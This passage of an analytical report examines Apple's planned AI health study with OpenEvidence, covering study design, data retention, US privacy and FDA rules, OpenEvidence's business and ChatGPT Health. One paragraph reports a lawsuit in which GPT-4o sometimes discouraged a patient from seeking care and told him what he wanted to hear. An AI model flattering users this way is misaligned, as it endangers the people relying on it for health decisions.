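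Apple could correct part of this by weighting. If people over 65 made up 5% of participants but 20% of the population it wanted to describe, it could count each of them four times. This works only if the older people in the study resemble older people outside it, and a 70-year-old with a new iPhone who volunteers for AI research may not be typical. Researchers can weight for age and income because the census measures them, but it doesn't measure how much people trust Apple.

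Some findings don't depend much on who joins the study. If clinicians found that the plain-language version of OpenEvidence's material often left out a warning, Apple would have a fault to fix. The rate might differ for other users because they would ask about other things.

### What size is good for

A large study can pick up rare events that a small one would probably miss. If one participant in 10,000 came to serious harm after following an answer, we would expect about 20 cases in a study of 200,000 people, and probably none in a study the size of the Oxford trial, which had 1,298. Twenty cases would be enough to look for a pattern, such as several people misreading the same kind of answer about blood thinners. But Apple would first have to hear about the harm, and someone in hospital is unlikely to fill in surveys, so it would need another route, such as an easy way for participants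 or their families to report problems.

A large study also makes it possible to study small groups. If 200,000 people took part, about 1,000 would have a condition that affects one person in 200, compared with about ten in a study of 2,000. A group of 1,000 is enough to measure comprehension to within roughly three percentage points. However, 200,000 is Apple's maximum, not the number of people who have joined.

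Large collections of conversations are also good for describing what people ask. Taysom, Sounderajah and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January 2026. They used an LLM to sort the conversations into 12 main types of request, and checked the results against human experts' sorting. They could then describe the topics, who the questions were about, and how use varied with the device and the time of day. This kind of analysis doesn't depend on people answering surveys, because everyone who uses the chatbot leaves a record. But the record rarely shows whether the person understood the reply or what they did afterwards. Apple could combine conversation records with survey answers, if enough participants respond.

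A study that lasts more than a year can also track how the same people's habits change. Someone might check every link in the first week and none by the sixth month. That would matter because an app that people use carefully at first could become riskier as they get used to it. Most of the experiments with lay users were too short to detect such a change.

Apple would have to separate changes in people from changes in the app. OpenEvidence launched new models in September 2026 and will probably launch more during the study. If comprehension rose in the seventh month, participants might have become better readers, or a new model might have written clearer answers. Apple could tell the difference more easily if it recorded which version wrote each answer and gave some participants new versions before others. The season matters too, since people ask more about coughs in winter, and a study lasting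 a little over a year covers most months only once.

### Randomised comparisons inside the app

Two of Apple's stated aims are to find out what drives trust and how personal data affect people's understanding. These are questions about cause and effect, so Apple could answer them much better by randomly assigning participants different versions of the app than by only observing them.

To test the effect of HealthKit data, the study could take 20,000 participants who had agreed to share their data and let the app use it for a random half of them. Both groups would take the same kind of comprehension test. If 72% of those whose answers used their data passed, and 70% of the others did, the two-point difference would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The study's size would help here, because with only 1,000 participants the margin would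 be about 5.6 points and a real two-point difference would probably go unnoticed.

A third group, shown their own readings above an answer that gave only general advice, would make the experiment more informative. If they trusted the answer as much as people whose advice used their readings, then seeing familiar numbers was enough to raise trust, and Apple would have reason to worry. Clinicians could grade the answers from all three groups to find out whether using the data improved the advice. The app should still check everyone's readings for warning signs, because it would be wrong to ignore an alarming result for the sake of an experiment.

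The same method would work for other features. Apple could show the links to some participants and hide them from others, or have the app ask follow-up questions in a random half of conversations. In each case it should compare how often people accept right answers, and how often they accept wrong ones, with and without the feature. A feature that raised acceptance of right answers from 90% to 95% and of wrong answers from 20% to 60% would increase trust but probably do harm.

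Randomly assigning people to different versions of the app can't show whether using it is better than not using it. For that, Apple would need to compare users with people who hadn't started using it. It could ask a random group of volunteers to wait a month before the app began answering their questions, and survey them in the meantime about their symptoms and doctor's visits. They would probably use Google or ChatGPT while they waited, much as the control group in the Oxford trial used its normal sources. That would make the comparison more realistic, since most people without the app would look up a worrying symptom elsewhere. Some would get tired of waiting and leave, so Apple would have to keep following them up or risk reintroducing selection bias.

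Random assignment also wouldn't make the participants more typical of the public. The effect of a feature often generalizes to other people better than an average trust score does, but not always. For example, personal data might help someone who has worn a watch every night for two years and do nothing for someone whose phone has only counted their steps.

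## What happens to participants' data, and which rules apply?

To follow participants' habits over a year, Apple has to keep some of their data and link each person's records, while OpenEvidence needs each question only until it has answered it. Apple has made specific promises about what data OpenEvidence receives and when OpenEvidence deletes it, but has said much less about what Apple itself keeps.

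### From the phone to OpenEvidence and Apple

Participants first give informed consent and answer questions about themselves, including their age and education, according to Inquisitr's *Apple seeks up to 200,000 U.S. participants for AI health study* (2026). Apple says the iPhone processes each health question and removes identifying details before OpenEvidence receives it. OpenEvidence deletes its copy within 24 hours, but neither Inquisitr nor Technopolis News says which cloud provider handles the data or whether that provider keeps logs or backups for longer.

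| Data | Who receives them | How long they keep them |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | OpenEvidence and a cloud provider, without identifying details; probably Apple | OpenEvidence up to 24 hours; Apple has announced no limit |
| Answers | The participant and OpenEvidence; probably Apple | The same |
| Ratings and comments | Apple | Apple has announced no limit |
| Survey responses | Apple, if the participant shares them | Apple has announced no limit |
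| HealthKit readings | The study app, if the participant agrees; possibly Apple's researchers and OpenEvidence | Apple has announced no limit for its own copies |

The table uses "probably" because Apple hasn't announced that it stores the questions and answers. But Apple could hardly study the quality of the responses without them, and it refers in its release to "the study data it maintains".

Apple (2020) explains how it usually handles participants' data in a general privacy policy for its health research apps. Apple's *Consumer Health Personal Data Privacy Policy* refers participants in such studies to that policy and to their consent form, so the general policy probably covers the new study too. However, it is six years old, and the consent form overrides it wherever the two conflict. The consent form also sets how long the data is kept.

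Under the 2020 policy, a random code replaces the participant's name, email address and phone number before the data reach Apple's systems. Apple hires another company to do any checks that require identifiable data. The lead researcher and other members of the study team may also hold data with names attached. Apple may see a participant's identity if the participant agrees to a transfer to Apple's technical support.

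Coded data aren't anonymous, because anyone with the list that matches codes to names can identify the participants. Apple needs some such link to connect a person's March survey with their April survey. This may explain the app's privacy label in the App Store. According to Inquisitr, citing Unite.AI, the label lists identifiers as data the app may collect and link to a user's identity, for analytics and to make the app work. The label and Apple's description of the data as anonymised can both be true if OpenEvidence gets questions without identifiers while Apple keeps a code for each participant.

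Participants choose which types of HealthKit data the app can read, and can change those choices later in the phone's settings. Withdrawing permission stops the app from reading more data but doesn't retrieve copies it has already sent. The app could also read a heart rate and use it on the phone without sending it to Apple's researchers. OpenEvidence would receive the reading only if the app adds it to the question before the search.

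Under the 2020 policy, Apple stops collecting new data when someone withdraws from a study, but may keep and use what it already has. Deleting the app doesn't count as withdrawing. Keeping these records can help researchers reduce the bias that dropouts can cause. But a participant who regrets asking about a sexually transmitted infection may care more about having the question deleted.

Apple also promises that study data won't train AI models, much as OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models on ChatGPT Health data, according to Healthcare Dive. Apple could still use participants' conversations to choose between two models or to improve the instructions a model receives. Under the 2020 policy, a consent form may allow coded data to be used to develop health-related products, among other purposes.

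### How a question can identify someone without a name

Suppose a participant types, "I'm 43, I teach at the elementary school here, and my myasthenia has been worse since I had the twins. Can I take azithromycin?" Myasthenia gravis is a disease that weakens the muscles, and azithromycin is a common antibiotic. The message contains no name, address or phone number. If the disease affects about one person in 5,000, a county of 60,000 people would have about 12 cases. Around six would be women, and if one woman in eight is in her forties, the expected number of women in their forties with the disease is below one. Anyone who knew which county she lived in could probably work out who wrote the message, even if it didn't mention her job or the twins.

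The message doesn't name the county, but other data might reveal it. An IP address often gives a rough location, and the 2020 policy lists state of residence among the details Apple's studies may collect.

Software can find phone numbers and email addresses fairly reliably because they follow patterns. It has more trouble with names, since some surnames, such as Graves and Parkinson, are also the names of diseases. The software also can't remove every revealing detail without making the answer less reliable. Azithromycin can make myasthenia worse, so if the phone deleted the name of the disease to protect the participant's privacy, OpenEvidence might tell her the drug was fine. The phone could safely delete the mention of the school and perhaps of the twins, although a recent pregnancy can also affect the answer.

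US health privacy law has a standard for de-identifying medical records. Under the simpler of its two methods, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including exact dates and most places smaller than a state, and must not know of any way to identify the person from what is left. Apple hasn't said whether its software meets this standard.

Even harmless questions can identify someone if there are enough of them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. *New York Times* reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly from her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, her town, and for people called Arnold. Her published searches also included a health query, "numb fingers".

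Deleting questions within a day makes it hard for OpenEvidence to build such a history. Apple's copy is a greater risk if Apple keeps a year of questions under one code, along with the participant's age, education, surveys and heart rate. Inquisitr reports that Apple plans to make its findings broadly available. Under the 2020 policy, published findings must not identify participants. Tables of averages should be safe, but if Apple gave outside researchers the conversations themselves, someone would first have to read or filter them to remove details like the school and the twins.

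### Courts, agencies and other researchers

The 2020 policy also allows Apple to disclose data to health agencies, to researchers the consent form permits, and to police or litigants with a valid subpoena or court order. In a merger or sale, the data can go to the new owner. Apple limits access to its systems and protects the buildings that house them, but says in the policy that "total confidentiality cannot be guaranteed".

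Privacy advocates worry especially about subpoenas because people ask health questions they wouldn't want a prosecutor to read. US prosecutors have already used search histories and private messages as evidence in abortion cases, and a question about illegal drugs could be just as sensitive.

Deleting data protects participants only if it happens before a court orders the data preserved. In May 2025, a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until September. A court could give OpenEvidence or Apple a similar order, although OpenEvidence's copy would reveal less because identifying details are removed.

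A certificate of confidentiality gives some studies stronger protection. It forbids researchers from handing over identifiable data in most legal proceedings unless the participant consents. Studies funded by the National Institutes of Health get one automatically, and privately funded studies can apply for one. Apple doesn't mention a certificate in its release.

### HIPAA

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, doesn't protect all health information, though many Americans assume it does. Its privacy rules bind most doctors and hospitals, health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. Apple doesn't belong to any of these groups when it runs a research app for people who sign up directly. OpenEvidence may have HIPAA duties when it handles patient information for a hospital, but it isn't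 working for one in this study.

HIPAA probably doesn't cover most of the study's data, and the same information can gain or lose protection as it passes from one holder to another. HIPAA protects a low haemoglobin result in the hospital's records. If the patient downloads it to their iPhone and shares it with the study app, HIPAA no longer applies to that copy. If they show the app's summary to their doctor, who adds it to their chart, HIPAA protects the version in the chart.

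If a hospital were helping to run the study, HIPAA could cover the hospital's own records. Brigham and Women's Hospital helps run the earlier Apple Health Study, but Apple names no hospital as a partner in the new one.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center and other privacy groups have long criticised this gap in the law because companies outside HIPAA are often bound mainly by their own promises. Apple's promises are fairly strong by the standards of consumer apps, but most participants have no way to check them. The 2020 policy also lets Apple change its terms if it notifies participants of material changes.

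### Research rules and ethics review

The Common Rule, the main set of federal rules on research with human subjects, applies to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. It requires informed consent and, for most studies that carry more than minimal risk, review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits. Apple mentions no federal funding, so the Common Rule probably doesn't apply automatically. Some states go further; Maryland, for example, requires research on people to follow the federal rules whoever pays for it, which could matter for a study that recruits across the country.

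An independent ethics board (IRB) has probably reviewed the study. Apple's App Store rules require such a board's approval before an app can conduct health research on people. Apple also requires it for studies that use ResearchKit, its toolkit for research apps, but hasn't said whether the new app does. The 2020 policy also refers to an independent board that reviews each study and protects participants' rights.

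In a study like this, the board should ask whether the consent form makes clear who will read participants' questions and what happens if someone describes an emergency. Privacy can conflict with safety. If a participant writes about planning to harm themselves, OpenEvidence shouldn't know who they are, and Inquisitr reports that the study provides no live medical monitoring. Someone at Apple's contractor might be able to match the participant's code to a phone number, but perhaps days later. The 2020 policy allows the study team to contact even people who have withdrawn if there is a "serious, actionable medical need", but it doesn't explain how anyone would notice one.

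### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act if a company breaks its privacy promises. If OpenEvidence kept questions for a month, or Apple trained a model on them, the FTC could treat Apple's statements as deceptive whether or not HIPAA applied. The FTC would first have to learn that this had happened, most likely from a whistleblower, a journalist or a data breach.

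The FTC also has a Health Breach Notification Rule for health apps outside HIPAA. A company covered by the rule must tell affected users about a breach within 60 days, and tell the FTC at the same time if the breach affects 500 people or more. A "breach" includes sharing data without permission as well as hacking. In its first case under the rule, in 2023, the FTC accused GoodRx, a prescription discount company, of passing users' health information to Facebook, Google and others. GoodRx paid $1.5 million.

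It's unclear whether the rule covers the study app. The rule applies to personal health records, which are electronic records that can draw health information from several sources and are managed "by or primarily for the individual". The app fits the first part of that definition because it can draw on both HealthKit and what people type. But Apple collects the study's data mainly for research, so it could argue that the records aren't managed primarily for the participant. The FTC could reply that someone who asks the app about their own lab results is using it for themselves.

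### State laws and their research exemptions

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023, partly to protect health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Companies need a person's consent to collect health data unless the data is necessary for a service the person asked for. Sharing the data requires separate consent, with the same exception. People can have their data deleted and can sue if a company breaks the law. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it.

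Participants in Washington may not have those rights in this study. The Act exempts data from research governed by the Common Rule, the Food and Drug Administration's rules on human subjects, or an international standard for clinical trials. It also exempts research that follows such requirements, so a privately funded study could qualify by complying voluntarily. California's main privacy law has a similar exemption for biomedical research, although it's debatable whether a study of how people use a chatbot is biomedical.

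A Washington resident therefore has a legal right to have an ordinary health app delete their questions, but a participant in the study may have only the rights the consent form offers. Legislators had a reason to exempt research, since participants who deleted their data halfway through could distort the results. They also assumed that an ethics board would protect participants in place of the usual rights, so it would help if Apple said publicly which board approved the study and which standards it follows.

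### How the FDA treats advice to patients

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and it must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations themselves so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. OpenEvidence's citations help its product for doctors qualify.

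This exclusion doesn't cover the study app because the app advises patients. In January 2026 the FDA revised its decision support guidance to relax some of its policy on software for clinicians, such as tools that give a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate, but the exclusion still doesn't cover software for patients or their carers. The app's links to journal articles don't change this, because the exclusion depends on a trained reader who can judge the evidence.

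Even if the app falls outside the exclusion, it isn't necessarily a regulated device. Software that only gives patients general education or reference material isn't a device, and the law also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Advice to build up aerobic exercise to lower a resting heart rate would probably fit one of these categories.

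The FDA's guidance on general wellness products, also revised in January 2026, allows somewhat more. A low-risk wellness product can use measurements from a wearable device and suggest seeing a professional when a reading is outside the normal range for wellness use, but it shouldn't name a disease or recommend a treatment. The app would be close to what the guidance allows if it told a participant that their heart rate had risen by 12 beats per minute and a check-up might be worthwhile, but adding that their low haemoglobin pointed to anaemia would look much more like a diagnosis.

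Even then, the FDA might choose not to act. In a separate policy on software, it lists low-risk functions that may be devices but that it doesn't intend to regulate for now. These include tools that take a checklist of common symptoms and return possible conditions, with advice on when to see a doctor. The FDA wrote this with fixed checklists in mind. A chatbot is much harder to classify because it might explain what cholesterol is in one message and comment on a participant's chest pain in the next.

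If the FDA considered the app a device, its rules for testing unapproved devices could apply, along with its own requirements for consent and ethics review, even though the study is privately funded. Apple wouldn't necessarily need the FDA's permission in advance, because a sponsor can usually go ahead once an IRB agrees that the device poses no significant risk.

### What Apple's disclaimer settles

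Apple states that the app isn't meant to diagnose or treat anything. The FDA's definition of a device depends on intended use, and this disclaimer is evidence of what Apple intends. Participants also learn from it that no doctor is treating them.

The FDA can consider a product's design and marketing even when the product carries a disclaimer. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, a maker of fitness wristbands, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop said the feature was for wellness, not medical use, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high blood pressure. The 2026 wellness guidance is more permissive about such features, so the FDA might be more lenient today. For the study app, it could consider how Apple invites people to share lab results and what the answers say about those results.

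The disclaimer also doesn't determine who is responsible if someone is harmed. A court might count it in Apple's favour, but would probably also consider whether the answer was produced carelessly and whether a reasonable person would have relied on it. Where the federal research rules apply, a consent form can't waive participants' right to sue for negligence.

Apple also cannot control how people interpret the answers. Someone who reads that migraines are a common cause of headaches may well conclude that they have a migraine, even if Apple doesn't call the answer a diagnosis.

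## Why would a tool built for doctors answer the public?

Doctors use OpenEvidence for free, and the company makes its money by showing them advertisements for drugs and medical devices. Patients can't prescribe drugs and are much less able to judge an answer, so it isn't obvious what OpenEvidence gains from Apple's study. The company has said little about its reasons, but the most likely one is that the study gives it lay users without the cost and risk of launching its own consumer product.

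### How OpenEvidence grew

Daniel Nadler's previous company, Kensho, used AI to analyse financial data for investors, and S&P Global bought it for $550 million in 2018. According to Contrary Research, Nadler and Zachary Ziegler founded OpenEvidence in 2021 because they thought doctors, like investors, were struggling to keep up with a fast-growing literature. Nadler says in eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* that reading only the new evidence in the top ten journals and the latest changes to a specialty's guidelines would take nine hours a day. Patients don't have this problem, because they need advice about their own condition, such as what to do about a sore knee.

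Nadler funded the company himself at first. It let doctors sign up directly rather than selling to hospitals. To join, they used either a hospital email address or the number the federal government issues to licensed providers. "Doctors are consumers," Nadler told Sequoia Capital when asked why so many had joined so quickly.

OpenEvidence then bought access to journals. TIME's *Daniel Nadler* reports that an agreement of February 2025 covers everything *The New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1990. A second, in June 2025, added the full text of the American Medical Association's 13 journals, according to EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*. *OpenEvidence*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, also lists the publisher Wiley, Cochrane (which publishes systematic reviews) and several specialist medical societies. These licences let OpenEvidence's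 software use the full articles, but participants in Apple's study can't necessarily read them. Someone who follows a link might see only the abstract, which often leaves out the details needed to check a claim.

The company has grown very quickly since early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | Around January 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations per month (company figures) | about 3 million | 18 million | nearly 27 million (April 2026) |
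| Annualised revenue (Sacra's estimates) | $7.9 million | $150 million | $300 million (July 2026) |
| Valuation | $1 billion | $12 billion | $15 billion (September 2026) |

In July 2026 OpenEvidence considered raising $200 million at a valuation of $20 billion, but was unlikely to go ahead because new shares would dilute the existing ones, according to PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026). Two months later it raised $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, attributes this valuation mainly to OpenEvidence's popularity with doctors. It is about 50 times the company's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate), so investors must expect it to grow a lot more.

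### How many doctors use it

Most of the figures on use come from OpenEvidence. The best known is that over 40% of US physicians use the product, which SiliconANGLE and Spichak both attribute to the company. OpenEvidence hasn't published how it calculated this figure, so "use" could mean opening the app every day or having tried it once.

In May 2026, OpenEvidence told NBC News that about 650,000 US physicians, or two-thirds of the total, used its tool (Boing Boing, *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice*, 2026). At 27 million consultations a month, that would average about 1.4 per physician per day. This is believable for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, and nurses and pharmacists probably account for some of the consultations.

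Some other figures are harder to reconcile. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?* (2026) gives a figure of 757,000, which it describes in one place as clinicians who use the tool regularly and in another as doctors who have signed up. That many US doctors would make up over three-quarters of the profession, but a month earlier the company had put the share at just over 40%. The larger figure probably includes other professions or inactive accounts.

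The claims about patients are even less precise. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenEvidence helped doctors treat more than 100 million patients in 2025. Nadler had earlier forecast in TIME that doctors using OpenEvidence would treat more than 50 million patients that year. That forecast could include every patient seen by a doctor who looks up only one case a week.

MedCity News cites an independent study of more than 1,000 physicians, in which OpenEvidence accounted for 45% of their reported AI use. Because this is a share of AI use rather than of doctors, it can't confirm the 40% or the two-thirds, but it does suggest that OpenEvidence is one of the main AI tools in American medicine.

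### What advertising would mean for patients

OpenEvidence sells ads that doctors see during the few seconds it takes to find the evidence for an answer. The ad may be a short video related to the doctor's search, and it disappears when the answer is ready. Nadler told MedCity News that the ad and the answer "are always separate". The company's privacy policy allows it to record which topics a clinician engages with and use this to tailor the ads.

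According to Sacra, advertisers can pay $1,000 or more per thousand views, or at least a dollar each time a doctor sees an ad. Ordinary web ads usually cost a few dollars per thousand views. OpenEvidence's July revenue works out to $25 million a month, or about 93 cents for each of April's 27 million consultations. Drug companies pay this much because doctors decide what to prescribe. Wachter writes in *Medicine’s AI Knowledge War Heats Up* that clinicians drive roughly 80% of US health spending.

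A patient is worth less to these advertisers than a doctor, but US law allows companies to advertise prescription drugs to the public, and patients can ask their doctor for a drug by name. Suppose someone asks why they can't sleep and watches an ad for a sleeping pill while they wait. The answer might correctly recommend trying behavioural therapy first, and the person might still ask their doctor for the pill. Keeping the ad separate from the answer wouldn't prevent this. Matching ads to searches would also be more intrusive for patients, because a patient's search for HIV treatment may reveal far more about their own health than a doctor's would.

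Neither Apple's release nor ABC News's report on the launch mentions advertising or any payment between Apple and OpenEvidence, so it isn't publicly known whether either company pays the other. Ads in the study app seem unlikely, partly because they would interfere with what Apple is trying to measure. If participants saw a drug company's video before each answer, a low trust score might reflect what they thought of the video. OpenEvidence's promise to delete questions wouldn't prevent such ads, because the company could still match an ad to the question a participant had just asked.

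Ads in the study wouldn't earn OpenEvidence much anyway. If all 200,000 places filled and each participant asked two questions a month, ads at 93 cents a question would bring in about $4.5 million a year, or 1.5% of the company's annualised revenue. A successful product for all iPhone owners would be worth far more and wouldn't need ads. Sacra reports that OpenEvidence is developing an ad-free version for large hospital systems, and Apple could similarly pay a fee.

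### What OpenEvidence might gain

If two-thirds of US physicians already use OpenEvidence, its number of US physician users can grow by at most half. Michael Robinson of Craft Ventures, an investor in the company, told MedCity News that it could expand to nurses, pharmacists, medical students and other countries. Sacra suggests it could also offer services for drug companies and its own treatments for rare cancers, but neither Sacra nor Robinson mentions the public.

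OpenEvidence doesn't seem to have launched or announced a consumer product, and Nadler doesn't seem to have said whether he wants one. Apple's release quotes Sumbul Desai and Robert Wachter but nobody from OpenEvidence. In a news story excerpted on Currier's ethics blog, Nadler said of his product, "It's not an oracle, it's a tool", and added that knowledge workers still matter, which suggests he had expert users in mind.

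The promises about training and deletion also largely prevent OpenEvidence from learning from people's use of its tool in Apple's study, as it usually does. Nadler told MedCity News that the company learns from doctors' questions where there are gaps in clinical knowledge, and that it also learns from how doctors reason. He told Wachter that it has staff and clinician users rate draft answers, and trains its AI on the ratings.

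OpenEvidence could still benefit from the findings if Apple shares or publishes them. If Apple decides to launch a product, OpenEvidence could also benefit from being the supplier Apple already knows. According to Technopolis News, Apple wants to complete the study before deciding "what, if anything, to ship". OpenEvidence also has a competitive reason to learn about patients. OpenAI has offered a free version of ChatGPT to verified clinicians since April 2026 and has a separate health feature for the public, so it can reach both clinicians and patients. Working with Apple lets OpenEvidence try serving patients in an app that carries Apple's name.

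### When the reader is the patient

Some patients already read text written by OpenEvidence. Its product for doctors can draft patient instructions and discharge summaries, according to Sacra. A clinician can correct those drafts before patients see them, but in the study app the participant may be the only person who reads the answer.

OpenEvidence relies heavily on doctors' training when it argues that its answers are good. In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) said that physicians in a Stanford-Harvard study had chosen it over every other AI chatbot combined. It argued that doctors train for over a decade and can tell "within a handful of queries" whether an AI is good enough, so their continued use is evidence of quality. The argument has some merit, although doctors also value a tool that is fast and free. It is much weaker for lay users, who find wrong answers about as convincing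 as right ones.

Doctors also ask better questions. Wachter describes asking OpenEvidence about a 75-year-old man with a rare blood disorder, hospitalized with a fever and probable pneumonia. Doctors had given him the antibiotic Zosyn, and his liver then began to fail. Wachter included three liver test results, one extremely high and two normal. In about ten seconds, OpenEvidence listed the likely causes, including a drug reaction, followed by dangerous ones that a doctor shouldn't miss.

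The man's daughter might have typed, "Dad went in with pneumonia and now there's something wrong with his liver. Is it the antibiotic?" It's a good question, but it leaves out the blood disorder, the name of the drug and the test results. Perhaps nobody had told her about the two normal results, which make a blocked bile duct less likely.

Wachter also translated the case for readers without medical training, describing the test results as "a distinctive pattern of blood tests". That is much easier to read, but it leaves out which tests were high and which were normal, which a doctor would need to know. Wachter is an experienced writer who understood the case well, and his simpler version still lost this detail. The omission does no harm in a newsletter, but it could remove the most useful part of an answer that someone plans to show their doctor.

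Patients often can't tell which details matter. In *AI Isn't Ready for Your Patients*, a physician's newsletter, liminalmd gives the example of "irritable", which good paediatricians take very seriously in a baby with a fever. A parent might use the word for a baby who is merely grumpy, or leave it out because all babies cry. Wachter writes in *ChatGPT Health* that before responding to a patient with shortness of breath, he would want to know about chest pain, cough, fever and swollen legs. He would also want to know whether one leg or both were swollen, since swelling in one leg suggests a blood clot and swelling in both suggests heart failure. A doctor who turns to OpenEvidence has usually asked these questions already.

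Fear and urgency also matter. A doctor who sees a clot in the liver's veins on a list of possible diagnoses can order a scan, but a patient who reads the same list at two in the morning has to choose between going to the emergency room and waiting anxiously for the clinic to open.

Patients may also return to the same worry for months. Wachter discusses a lawsuit against OpenAI by Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida. Winters talked to GPT-4o for more than a year about symptoms such as groin pain, numbness and dizziness. The chatbot sometimes told him to get medical help and sometimes discouraged it, and it recommended that he spend much of his time reclining. In July 2025 doctors found a massive blood clot in his lungs. Wachter doubts the lawsuit's claim that reclining caused the clot, and thinks the main problem was that the model told an emotionally invested patient what he wanted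 to hear. Researchers have mostly tested OpenEvidence on single questions and short cases, which can't show whether it would tell patients what they want to hear over a year of conversation.

### Wachter's case for shared tools

Wachter's answer to these difficulties, in Apple's release, is that patients who use a version of the same trustworthy tool as their doctors will arrive prepared and have better conversations. At present, a patient might bring an answer from ChatGPT to a doctor who has just read a different one on OpenEvidence, and they could spend half the appointment working out why the two disagree. If both answers drew on the same studies, the doctor and patient could instead discuss whether the treatment suited this patient.

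Wachter discusses his book about AI in health care, *A Giant Leap*, in Health Populi's *dr wachter bets on a giant leap for ai in health care* (2026). He has ties to the industry. MedCity News names him as a notable user of OpenEvidence, and he has interviewed Nadler and praised the product in his newsletter. He has also disclosed that OpenAI may support a documentary based on his book and that he sits on the board of a malpractice insurer. He discloses no financial tie to Apple or OpenEvidence in the two newsletter posts discussed here. Apple's release gives only his university position, so it's unclear whether he advises on the study or was paid for his endorsement.

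A patient and a doctor may get different answers from the same tool because they will ask different questions. The doctor's version may also have more information about the patient. According to Sacra, clinicians at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, can have OpenEvidence take account of a patient's medications, allergies and previous procedures. The study app can use only what participants type or share from their phones. If the app describes a drug as safe and the doctor's version describes it as unsafe, the reason could be an allergy that the patient forgot to mention. Such a disagreement is useful, and it would be easier to resolve if both tools used the same sources.

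A more serious problem is that a patient and doctor who use the same AI can get the same wrong answer. Suppose the patient and the doctor each consult an AI before each of 10,000 appointments, and each AI is wrong 5% of the time. If the two AIs err independently, the doctor's will be wrong in 500 appointments, and the patient's will be wrong in only 25 of those. In the other 475, the patient arrives with a right answer that could make the doctor reconsider. If they use the same AI and get the same answers, both will be wrong in all 500, and neither will have a conflicting answer to prompt them to check.

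Independent mistakes would also take up doctors' time. In another 475 appointments, only the patient's AI would be wrong, and the doctor would have to explain why. Real AI systems also learn from much of the same literature, so separate tools would share more mistakes than this example assumes. Some patients would never mention that their app disagreed with the doctor. Using different tools would therefore help in fewer than 475 of 10,000 appointments, though probably in some.

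Patients and doctors who use the same tool could also mistake its repeated answer for a second opinion. For example, a patient might say that the app recommended a drug, and the doctor might check OpenEvidence and find the same recommendation. Advertising could add to this problem if OpenEvidence ever showed ads to patients, because a company could promote a sleeping pill to someone on their phone and then to their doctor during the appointment.

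Wachter recognizes some of these dangers. He has written that whichever company dominates clinical decisions will have "enormous influence" over patients' outcomes and health spending, and that competition between OpenEvidence, UpToDate and the records company Epic should be good for patients. He also wants assessors to check patients' AI tools for bias from undisclosed conflicts of interest. His argument for shared tools doesn't require everyone to use OpenEvidence, since several companies could each offer a version for doctors and one for patients. A doctor whose patient used the same company's app could still question and examine the patient before looking at either version's answer, and check anything doubtful in a different source.

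## How does Apple's approach compare with ChatGPT Health and Amazon Health AI?

OpenAI and Amazon each released an AI health assistant in January 2026, ten months before Apple opened its study. Both assistants can read people's medical records, and Amazon's can also book a doctor's appointment. In an independent test, OpenAI's assistant sometimes told people with emergencies to see a doctor in a day or two, though the most quoted figure from that test comes from only four patient descriptions.

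### ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health began as a separate space inside ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it on 7 January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), with a waitlist and access for a small group of early users. People in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area weren't eligible. On 23 July OpenAI began rolling it out to US users aged 18 or over, including those on the free plan, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

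ChatGPT users can ask health questions without connecting any personal data. To get answers based on their own information, they can connect Apple Health (the iPhone app that displays HealthKit data), records from supported US hospital systems, the lab-testing company Function Health, or Amazon's primary care service, One Medical. An iPhone owner can therefore already give ChatGPT the kinds of data that Apple is studying.

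More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to the July announcement. OpenAI gave a figure of over 230 million in January and repeated it on 18 June in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The June figure was probably out of date, since it's unlikely that 70 million more people started asking about health in the next five weeks. These totals cover all of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's announcements don't include the number of people who have connected their records.

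Among early users with access to the separate space, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, because health often came up during other tasks, such as planning meals. Since July, ChatGPT has been able to use connected health information in any conversation with the user's permission. It asks each time by default, but users can turn these prompts off.

The redesign also narrowed OpenAI's privacy promises. In January the company said that information in the Health space would never carry over into other chats, and that it wouldn't train its foundation models on any conversation there. Its July promise not to train on health data covers only connected records, Apple Health data and conversations that use them. If someone asks about a lump without using connected data, their ordinary ChatGPT settings determine whether OpenAI can train on the conversation. When a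 user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but details already mentioned in chats remain until the user deletes those chats.

Neither launch announcement mentions HIPAA. Jordan Dale, chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, supports patients using ChatGPT Health but wants them to think carefully before sharing records with tools that HIPAA doesn't cover (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*). He also asks patients to show him the chat, which seems wise because a doctor who reads the whole conversation can see what the patient forgot to mention.

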